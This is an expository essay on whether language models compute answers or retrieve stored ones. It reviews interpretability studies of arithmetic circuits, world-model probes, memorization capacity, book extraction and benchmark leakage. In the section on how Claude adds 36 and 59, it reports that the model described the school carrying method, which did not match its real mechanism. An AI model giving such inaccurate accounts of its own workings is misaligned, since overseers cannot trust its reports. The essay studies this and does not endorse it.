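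Othello shows the same effect of training data. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on random games did well on their tests. Another, trained on about 110,000 championship games, usually failed to recognize when two openings led to the same board, and it failed as soon as they forced unexpected moves. Random play exposes a network to more of the possible states, reached by more paths. The random training sets were also the largest, but quantity can't be the whole explanation. The network trained on varied shortest paths did no better than the one trained on plain shortest paths, even though its training set had more than ten times as many routes.

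### Planets without gravity

Planetary orbits are a harder test, because people have predicted them well with more than one theory. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its forecasts accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

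The researchers then trained the network some more on examples of the force on each planet. If it already worked with something like Newton's laws, it should have needed few examples, but it predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions, they got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these formulas, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass and didn't depend on distance. The same procedure found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

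The experiment tests what a network learns easily, which is less direct evidence of how it makes its original forecasts. The network might represent positions and velocities in a form that a little extra training can't exploit. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a simpler problem in the released network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbors. Even after training, it had learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate gravity.

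Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates and added some noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions but only about 90% of the variation in the forces. With two positions, the probes recovered the forces better than the dimensions, accounting for 99.9% of the variation in the forces. The networks that fitted ellipses made better long-range forecasts.

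So good forecasts are not evidence that a network uses Newton's law, and neither are better ones. A network that can fit an ellipse to an orbit it has never encountered is generalizing, though with a rule that holds only for undisturbed orbits, so Liu and colleagues are too harsh when they say that fitting ellipses effectively memorizes the training distribution. If something knocked a planet off course, a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions should make wrong forecasts for a long time, while one that calculates the force from the last two should recover almost at once. Liu and colleagues expect differences of this kind but didn't test for them. They also relied on probes alone, so nobody has yet shown that changing the force signal changes the forecast.

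Vafa and colleagues also took Othello networks trained to predict the next move and trained them further to report the whole board. The reported boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right ones. The original training had evidently favored the differences between boards that affect the next move. Beckmann and colleagues found a milder version of this in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar signals. That network still had an accurate map, and the grouping made the network more robust, because if it confuses two such intersections it will still choose a legal turn.

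### From small networks to large ones

Positive results from these experiments are more secure than negative ones. When an edit to the board or the taxi's position changes the output exactly as the known rule predicts, the result is hard to explain unless the network uses an internal state. Three of the negative results looked different after a better question or setup was found: the failed linear probe for black and white discs, the incoherent map of the random-walk taxi network, and the missing force law. A failed test may mean that the structure is absent, that the network uses it unreliably, or that the researchers looked for it in the wrong form.

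The experiments also show that training on prediction alone can produce a network that calculates, or one that represents a board or a map, but they can't show how often this happens in large language models. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis of the addition network took a lot of manual work on a task with a single circuit, whereas larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. Nobody can write down the rule for a sensible conversation and check a network against it, as Nanda and colleagues could with 12,769 sums. People also don't write by choosing at random among all grammatical sentences, so the text that language models learn from may be more like championship Othello games than the random games that gave the clearest results. But that text is also vastly larger and more varied than any collection of Othello games, which could make up for this.

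The same methods also work on large models when the task has a known rule. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes an addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, that handles both ordinary sums and questions about months and weekdays.

Vafa and colleagues tried their compression test on language models in 2024, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 out of 1. They concluded that language models can solve such puzzles without a coherent world model. The taxi network also scored badly even though it contained an accurate map, so the score alone doesn't show whether GPT-4 lacked a model of the seats or had one and used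 it unreliably.

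## What examination of language models finds inside

Skeptics sometimes describe language models as real-life Blockheads, with some reason. GPT-4's training text probably ran to trillions of words and word pieces, including conversations by hundreds of millions of people, so it must have contained the answers to many test questions. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare a model that only reproduced such answers to a student who has found the answer key online. They treat this possibility as a null hypothesis, the default explanation until evidence rules it out. They think the evidence does so, because models also blend patterns from their training text into new passages.

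*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a strong and a weak form of the skeptical view. In the strong form, the model has in effect learned a table of which words tend to follow which sequences, and it continues a text by looking up the latest words in it. In the weak form, the model has many shallow rules, each of which exploits a correlation in text without reflecting how the subject matter works.

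Taken literally, the strong form fails because a complete table of conversations is too big to exist. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, a blog post from June 2026, uses this point against Hoel's argument that language models are not conscious. Size alone can't support the much bigger conclusion in the post's title. Nor does it rule out a model that stores millions of answers and handles every other question by picking the closest match.

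*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), an unfinished note, states the idea in terms of behavior, claiming that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. The note predicts that models will be far better at chess than at "chmess", a version with slightly altered rules, while people will be only somewhat better at chess. Under the theory, a model can succeed at a rare task if it can split the task into common ones, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and naming the capital of Bolivia. The theory's meaning depends largely on what counts as similar. If two sums are similar because the same procedure solves both, the theory is compatible with a model that has learned the procedure.

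### What would count as more than a table

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, concludes that representations drive at least some of what language models do, so the models don't work entirely by memorization and "stochastic table look-up". Yetman holds that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables reliable behavior towards the thing, and the state is part of what causes that behavior. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates by it, but not when they use it to soak up spilled milk.

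Block's tree arguably meets these four conditions too. The machine's position in the tree encodes the judge's name, and moving the machine to the matching position on another branch would change the name in its later replies. But each branch stores its own copy of everything, whereas a single city map works for any trip, including trips its makers never considered. Such reuse is therefore better evidence against a table than the four conditions alone.

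Beckmann and Queloz give an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Researchers there found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, where a feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to something recognizable. It becomes active in response to the bridge's name, descriptions of the bridge in several languages and pictures of it. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its own physical form was, the model answered that it was the bridge.

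Goldstein and Levinstein also conclude that language models have robust internal representations. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have beliefs and desires, because those would also require stable dispositions to act. Beckmann and Queloz think a single model can contain stored fragments, word statistics, rules of thumb and compact general procedures all at once. On their view, the useful question is which of these a model uses for a given task. Researchers have studied that question most closely for addition.

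### Many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses 226 − 68 as its running example. Llama3-8B, an open model, treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, the unit of text it reads and writes, so it has to output 158 in one step, without writing down any working.

To find the parts of the network that affect its answers, the researchers first replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. The parts they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by how highly it scored the correct answer. Using probes, they could read the answer reliably only at the final position in the text and from layer 16 onward. In each of the later layers, about 200 units, or 1.5% of the total, were enough.

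Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers is even, or when the two numbers are equal. Each unit adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the top answer. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one such pattern.

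The researchers then switched off all the units for one pattern at a time. On problems that fit the pattern, average accuracy fell only from 95% to 66%, because units for other patterns still contributed to the right answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off just 25 units per layer whose patterns fit the problem brought accuracy close to zero.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", neither a robust algorithm nor memorization. They are right that it isn't a table of answers. Roughly 25,000 subtractions of numbers below 1,000 have results between 150 and 180, so a unit that responds to that range is very different from a table row, which holds the answer to one problem. But an earlier part of the network must work out that the result is in that range before the unit can respond. The heuristics describe how the model assembles an answer from such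 facts, but leave much of the calculation that produces those facts unexplained.

The rules also fail sometimes. Nikankin and colleagues found slightly more relevant units on the problems the model got wrong than on those it got right, though they had expected to find too few. On the problems it got wrong, the units gave the correct answer less support in total.

Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training and found the same kind of mechanism developing gradually. The small addition networks had first stored answers and later switched to calculating. But the earliest Pythia version that Nikankin and colleagues examined could already do arithmetic well, so they could have missed an initial period of storage.

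### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, along with Llama3.1-8B, and reached what looks like a competing explanation. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

In all three models, the researchers found that the internal activity for a number places it on several circles and along a line, an arrangement they call a helix. Positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models would then add by rotation, like the small networks that learned modular addition. In 36 + 59, for example, 36 is at 216 degrees on the circle of ten and 59 is at 324 degrees. The sum is 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. On the circle of 100, they are at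 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

As in the small networks, extra circles help to separate close answers. For example, 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100 but 36 degrees apart on the circle of ten. Numbers that differ by 100, such as 95 and 195, fall at the same point on all four circles but at different points on the line.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activity for that number with values calculated from the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer 86% as much as inserting the real activity did. Values from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it 37% as much. Removing the helix from the activity for that number hurt performance about as much as removing all of that activity.

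The evidence for the rotation itself is weaker. In GPT-J, the middle layers seem to build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the most influential units with values calculated from waves, they kept about 75% of the performance with the real inputs. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and only suppose that it uses trigonometric formulas. They also found the helix for the sum less influential in Llama3.1-8B, and say that rotation may be one method among several.

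The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. Suppose a unit's activity follows a wave that repeats every ten numbers and peaks at sums ending in 5. For sums ending in 4 or 6, the wave is still at 81% of its peak. A researcher who looks only at the unit's strongest responses will label it a rule for sums ending in 5, while one who fits a curve to all its responses will call it part of a circle. The remaining disagreement is about whether the model computes one representation of the sum that many later units use, or whether separate rules happen to agree. GPT-J has layers that build and then use a helix for the sum, which favors the first view, at least for that model. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

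In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether three Llama models use the same units for a calculation when it appears in symbols, in Python code and in a word problem. They found a core set of units used in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the activity of the shared units from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

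The sharing is evidence against separate tables for each format. The repairs are less informative than the percentage suggests, because the copied activity came from a run on the same two numbers, in the layers where the answer first becomes readable. The researchers may partly have been copying an answer the model had already computed. The shared units clearly carry the answer, but they may not do all of the calculation.

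### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network out of 30 million features, then followed how the active features influenced one another. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run side by side:

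1. On the rough path, features for the approximate size of the numbers activate one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feature activates another for a sum near 92.
2. On the exact path, features for the last digits activate one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. That feature activates another for a sum that ends in 5.
3. Both paths raise the score of 95, which becomes the answer.

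The rough path doesn't have to be very accurate. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than five away from the true sum is good enough. An estimate of 92, for example, is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 from the last digits to the tens. But when the researchers asked it how it had reached the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1. This was a plausible explanation of addition, but it poorly described the model's own mechanism.

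*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* had earlier described a similar split, in which some layers mainly approximate the size of the sum and others mainly work out remainders, such as whether the sum is odd or even.

Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a "lookup table" feature because the model has memorized which last digit goes with each pair of last digits. A lookup table in Block's sense would store the full answer to every sum, which takes 10,000 entries for two numbers below 100. An idealized version of Claude's method could use only 500. It would sort the numbers into twenty bands of five and store one estimate for each pair of bands, which takes 400 entries, and the last digits would take another 100. For 36 and 59, the middles of the bands are 37 and 57, so the estimate is 94. The last digits 6 and 9 give 5, and the nearest number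 to 94 ending in 5 is 95. The estimate is never off by more than four, so this method gives the right answer for all 10,000 sums.

This scheme is still less general than the school method, whose grid of digits never has to grow. For numbers below 1,000, it needs 40,000 estimates, though the table for the last digits still needs only 100 entries. A network could avoid this growth by representing each number's size as a quantity and adding the quantities, but it would need greater precision as the numbers got longer.

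The best evidence against a table of answers is that Claude uses the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 in other contexts too. It is active in a table of astronomical observations, where an observation that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes ends at minute 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so the volume's year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

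The model can also use a stored result as an intermediate step. To complete (4 + 5) × 3, it activates features for 4 + 5 that would normally promote the answer 9. Other features indicate that a multiplication follows, and the model outputs 27. A table of answers would need separate rows for the plain sum, the observation, the citation and the multiplication, but in Claude several procedures use the same small table, much like the grid of digits in Levesque's summation pamphlet.

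### Separating memories from shared machinery

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Goodfire tried to separate stored text from shared processing across whole weight matrices. They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction.

For a single memorized passage, small changes to the weights in certain directions raise the loss steeply. These directions differ from passage to passage, so their effects mostly average out over many texts. Directions that matter for many texts still show noticeable curvature in the average. So Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens and split the weight matrices into components ranked by curvature. In three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, they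 kept the high-curvature components that made up 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest.

Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word, and afterwards it completed 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing among, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Other abilities suffered very unequally:

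| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

An edit that removed nearly all of the model's recitation did not ruin its logical reasoning, as it should have if the model were only a table of stored text. The edit also damaged the model's arithmetic, which is harder to explain. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found 4 × 20 and 2 × 80, but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

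Merullo and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the model may have memorized the sums, or it may calculate them with directions that few other tasks use. The studies of addition make the second more plausible, since a feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is useless for most text. Frequency also affects the recall of facts. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78%. The ranking therefore seems to separate rarely used directions from widely used ones, which overlaps with the distinction between memory and calculation but isn't the same.

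An experiment with images gives cleaner evidence. Researchers trained a network on pictures, a tenth of which had random labels that it could learn only by storing them. The network gave 81.6% of the mislabeled pictures their assigned label and 10.5% their true one. After a similar edit, it gave 3.5% their assigned label and 66.5% their true one, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Evidently, the network had learned general rules that could classify most of the mislabeled pictures correctly, but stored exceptions overrode those rules.

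### A table of circuits

The March 2026 essay *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* presents the most interesting version of the weak form of the Blockhead view. It proposes that language models are something like lookup tables whose entries are small circuits instead of answers. The discussions of agent structure had set lookup tables aside as a special case. The essay's author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as early 2026 models would pursue goals ruthlessly and be almost impossible to control, but current models didn't seem to the author to behave that way.

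Each circuit performs only a limited number of steps in sequence, but its output can feed into other circuits. The network can hold far more circuits than it has units because the circuits overlap, as the intersections did in the taxi network. A quick, highly parallel process picks the circuits that suit the problem. The author's "extremely speculative" guess is that a model with a trillion weights contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits.

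This would explain why, in the author's experience, models tend to try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to design a better one. It would also make safety training easier, because developers could in principle find the harmful circuits and weaken them one by one. The author admits that long written chains of reasoning complicate this account, since they let a model take many more steps in sequence.

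In several replies, commenters accept the description but not the conclusions. One points out that shallow circuits can combine into almost any behavior, just as logic gates combine into any program, so harmless circuits could together produce harmful behavior. Another asks what it would mean for a circuit that adds numbers or retrieves a fact to be "aligned".

Commenters also dispute the author's description of each new token as a bottleneck of about ten bits on what a model can carry between steps. Two of them explain that the model can also use its internal activity at earlier positions in the text, provided that activity comes from a lower layer. This gives it a much larger memory than the tokens alone.

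One commenter cites the helix as a problem for the essay, and another replies that circuits for modular addition are shallow too. The reply is sound, and the two paths in Claude also fit the essay's description quite well. But "lookup table" is a poor description of a system that selects procedures and feeds the output of one into the next, since Block's machine only retrieves replies. Such a system is closer to ordinary software, which also runs on a fixed stock of simple instructions.

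### How much remains unexplained

Probes and interventions establish less than the vivid examples may suggest. As with the Othello network, it takes an intervention to show that a model uses what a probe reads. Switching off one of Llama3-8B's heuristics had a moderate effect because others took over, so a small effect doesn't prove that a part is unimportant. A large effect can also mislead. Holding the bridge feature at ten times its maximum puts the network into a state that ordinary text never produces, so the result is weaker evidence about what the feature does at normal strength.

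Some of the agreement between a traced mechanism and the results of an intervention is also automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activity in earlier layers fixed while they change a feature, and they note that this guarantees some effects in those layers will match their diagram. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output, such as the shift from 1995 to 1998.

The explanations also cover only part of what happens. The readable substitute for Claude doesn't reproduce the network's activity exactly, and Lindsey and colleagues fill the gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret. They also take as given the model's attention patterns, which determine where it moves information from. Even with these simplifications, they get a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they publish the successes. The work on heuristics concentrates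 on sums that the model gets right and whose numbers are short enough to be single tokens. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of the Claude research, Anthropic's researchers write that they don't understand how models do most of the things they do.

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs. One good example of calculation is enough to refute the claim that a model only retrieves, but hand-picked examples can't show how much of its everyday output comes from storage.

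Even a single word of a model's output may not be clearly either worked out or looked up. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct association between Dallas and Austin that bypasses the Texas features. Both routes contribute to "Austin", so the model partly works the answer out and partly relies on a ready-made association.

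## What models in use do with stored and new material

If Claude answers "Austin" partly from a ready-made association, it must store that association in its weights, which have limited capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training small language models on text that had no pattern to learn. Each training string was 64 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token takes 11 bits to record and each string takes 704. A model can predict such strings better than chance only by storing them.

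The measurement works because better predictions allow shorter encodings. If a model gives a token probability *p*, standard coding can record it in about −log₂ *p* bits. A model that has learned nothing gives each token a probability of 1 in 2,048, so the 64-token string still takes 704 bits. If training raises the probability of every correct token to one half, the string takes only 64 bits, so the model must have stored the other 640. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over all the training strings.

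The models had between 100,000 and 20 million weights. Each model stored small sets of strings completely, but with larger sets the total it stored leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights, for example, reached 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 complete strings. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so models don't use most of the available bits to store training data.

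Other experiments have given lower figures than 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares that figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, from training on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and got about 0.8 bits for its own Transformers. Morris and colleagues describe their measurements as lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

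At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights would hold 3.6 × 10¹² bits. A table with a one-bit answer to each of Block's 10¹⁵ sensible sentences would need 10¹⁵ bits, about 280 times as many. This comparison is only illustrative, because Block picked the number of sentences arbitrarily and nobody has measured capacity on a model anywhere near that size. But even if every bit of a trillion 16-bit weights stored answers, the table would be about 60 times too big. If there were only 10¹² sensible sentences, the table would fit, but also covering the judge's second remark would take 10²⁴ entries.

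Capacity is also small compared with the training text. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it has one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens. If ordinary text carries about four bits per token, the model could store verbatim at most one token in two thousand, and doing so would use all its capacity.

### Whole books in the weights

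Ordinary text is harder to study than random strings, because a model can predict a passage well without having stored it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training passage that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that can multiply might produce all 31 digits even if it had never seen them. So they compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text, and counted as memorized only the bits that the first model saved in encoding the text beyond those the reference model saved.

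When the training set was small, models stored individual passages. Once the set exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about each passage and began to predict new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for separate passages has to share information between them. The small addition networks lost their stored answers for a different reason, weight decay, but in both cases the models shifted toward a general method because it used less of a limited resource.

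Morris and colleagues also checked how often a model could complete a training passage word for word. With very small training sets, it always could. With large ones, its success rate fell to almost exactly the rate for passages outside the training set, so a correct completion was no longer evidence of storage. But they had carefully removed duplicates from their text, whereas real training sets can contain many copies of a popular book.

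Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the researchers could extract nearly all of that book from the model word for word.

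This is compatible with the limits on capacity. At Shieber's rate of five bits per word, a novel of 80,000 words takes about 400,000 bits. A model with 70 billion weights could hold roughly 250 billion bits, so the novel would use less than two millionths of its capacity. A model can therefore store thousands of books and still have room for everything else it does. Generalization cannot explain the recitation, because knowing English and the novel's subject would not enable anyone to reconstruct the text sentence by sentence.

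*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) extends the work to four commercial models and reports that extraction doesn't always succeed. A failure doesn't show that the model hasn't stored the book, because some of these models have safeguards against reciting books. Successful recitation is better evidence, but only about that book. As the edit to OLMo-2 showed, a model can lose most of its stored passages and keep its skill at logic puzzles.

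### When test questions leak

Storage causes more trouble when the stored text includes test answers. Researchers often publish a benchmark's questions with their answers, other people copy and discuss them online, and developers then collect that text for training. Suppose a model can solve 60% of one kind of problem. If a third of a 1,000-question test has leaked and the model has stored those answers, it will get all 333 of them right and about 400 of the other 667. It will score 73% but still solve only 60% of new problems, so the higher score doesn't reflect a real improvement.

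A tester who can access the model but not its training data will have difficulty finding the leak. The usual method is to check whether the model predicts a passage unusually well. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for how well this works and confirmed it on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The formula implies that the method does no better than guessing on an average passage if the model was trained on a hundred or more tokens per weight, which they say is true of all current models. A test question that people have copied all over the web may be easier to detect than an average passage.

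Asking the model to recite the questions isn't a reliable check either. In some of the same experiments, the method identified training passages with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, even though the model could not complete any of them word for word. A model can evidently retain something about a passage without being able to reproduce it, which might be enough to help it answer a multiple-choice question.

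Such suspicions still arise. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra set a record on TasteVal, a benchmark for judgment about experiments. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the score might involve some leakage.

One remedy is to write new questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand school arithmetic problems designed to match a well-known public set. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest did about equally well on both sets. The same year, researchers at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by varying the names and numbers in the public problems. Scores generally fell, especially when the numbers changed. Both tests are now mainly of historical interest, because the models tested are several generations old and the arithmetic is elementary.

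A table of answers fails when the names and numbers in a question change, but a table of templates can still work. A program could store the pattern "so many items at such a price" with two blanks and an instruction to multiply, and it would be right whatever the numbers were. The blanks would work much like the register that holds the judge's name in a smaller version of Block's machine. If someone added an irrelevant number to the question, the program might put that number in one of the blanks. A correct answer is evidence against stored templates only if the new question differs in structure as well as wording.

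Another remedy is to keep the questions secret. François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks use visual puzzles that are meant to be unlike anything a model has encountered. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organizers report the best scores only on two hidden sets, to reduce the risk that a program has been fitted to the questions. One set is fully private. The other is called semi-private because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to its developer's computers. The puzzles also have to be fair, so at least two members of the public had solved each one in the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

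In the 2025 competition, the winning program scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. In 2026 the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The winning programs can all run offline, which makes a leak during testing much less likely. A table of answers to published puzzles could not achieve such scores. The programs may still rely on a collection of tricks suited to this type of puzzle, which is easier because the hidden puzzles belong to the same family as the public ones. The learning theory behind the Occam bound guarantees accuracy on fresh questions only if they come from the same source as the earlier ones.

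### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 colored squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the scoring compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number a person needs on a first attempt. A score of 100% means the model finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

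The best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one test setup and 99.9% with another. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, again with the second setup.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
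| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%.

The two setups differ in what the model can carry over from earlier in the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the standard setup as a minimal interface, the same for every company, in which the model must decide what to write in its notes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* attributes an earlier model's poor results partly to the standard setup, which discarded the model's reasoning and cut off the older part of the conversation.

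The model's weights are the same in both setups, so the 30-point gap comes from memory of the current game, not from anything extra that the model stored in training. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a player who has to remember which switch moves which wall must be in a different state after learning it, and the standard setup can erase that difference. GPT-6 Astra's results fit this explanation. It scored at least 96.7% with the adapted setup at every level of reasoning effort, including none, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard setup. A model that scores low on the standard setup may therefore have worked out the rules and then lost them.

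A stored list of moves can't explain these results unless the hidden games leaked. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and a program that tried actions at random would have needed far more. Familiarity with the games could still help a model. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, perhaps because it benefited from material about the public games or because those games are easier.

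ARC Prize also published some of the notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote while playing. They record where objects are, how long each movable part is, and which changes to make in which order. One records the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player is facing, and that the player is carrying nothing. In another test, the model could write and run code while playing a maze game with guards. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

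Zeng and colleagues' software requires this method: the model must write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything observed so far, and use it to plan its moves. In their own tests on the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35%, although they reran low-scoring games with more reasoning and kept the better result.

This kind of program is a world model in the full sense, since its variables track the game and the model plans with them. The notes are weaker evidence, since a model could write accurate notes but choose its moves some other way. One could test this by changing a note, such as by moving the player's recorded position two squares to the left, and checking whether the model's next moves suit the false position. The standard setup already provides part of the answer, because once it cuts off the older conversation, anything the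 model still knows about that part of the game has to come from its notes.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the system builds and manipulates symbolic world models, which he has long argued AI needs and has often criticized language models for lacking. He says the key question is how robust this ability is, and is disappointed that so little is known about how the system works. Both points are fair. ARC Prize itself notes that its games are deterministic, with fixed rules and definite goals, and that real situations are more complex. An explicit written world model also doesn't show how the network produced it. The weights might contain general methods for inferring rules, or a very large stock of game mechanics that the network tries one after another.

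### A proof that nobody had written

Somebody already knows the answer to every benchmark question, so any of those answers could leak. This includes the answers to very hard questions, such as those in FrontierMath Tier 4, on which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98%. An unsolved problem has no known answer to leak. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, and it tightly limits how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

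Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes the unusual form of the release, a four-page note and a huge body of code with no paper. The code is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day later, after four checks:

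1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks on all 175,187 files. The theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker checked the 1,484,729 declarations they depend on and found no errors.

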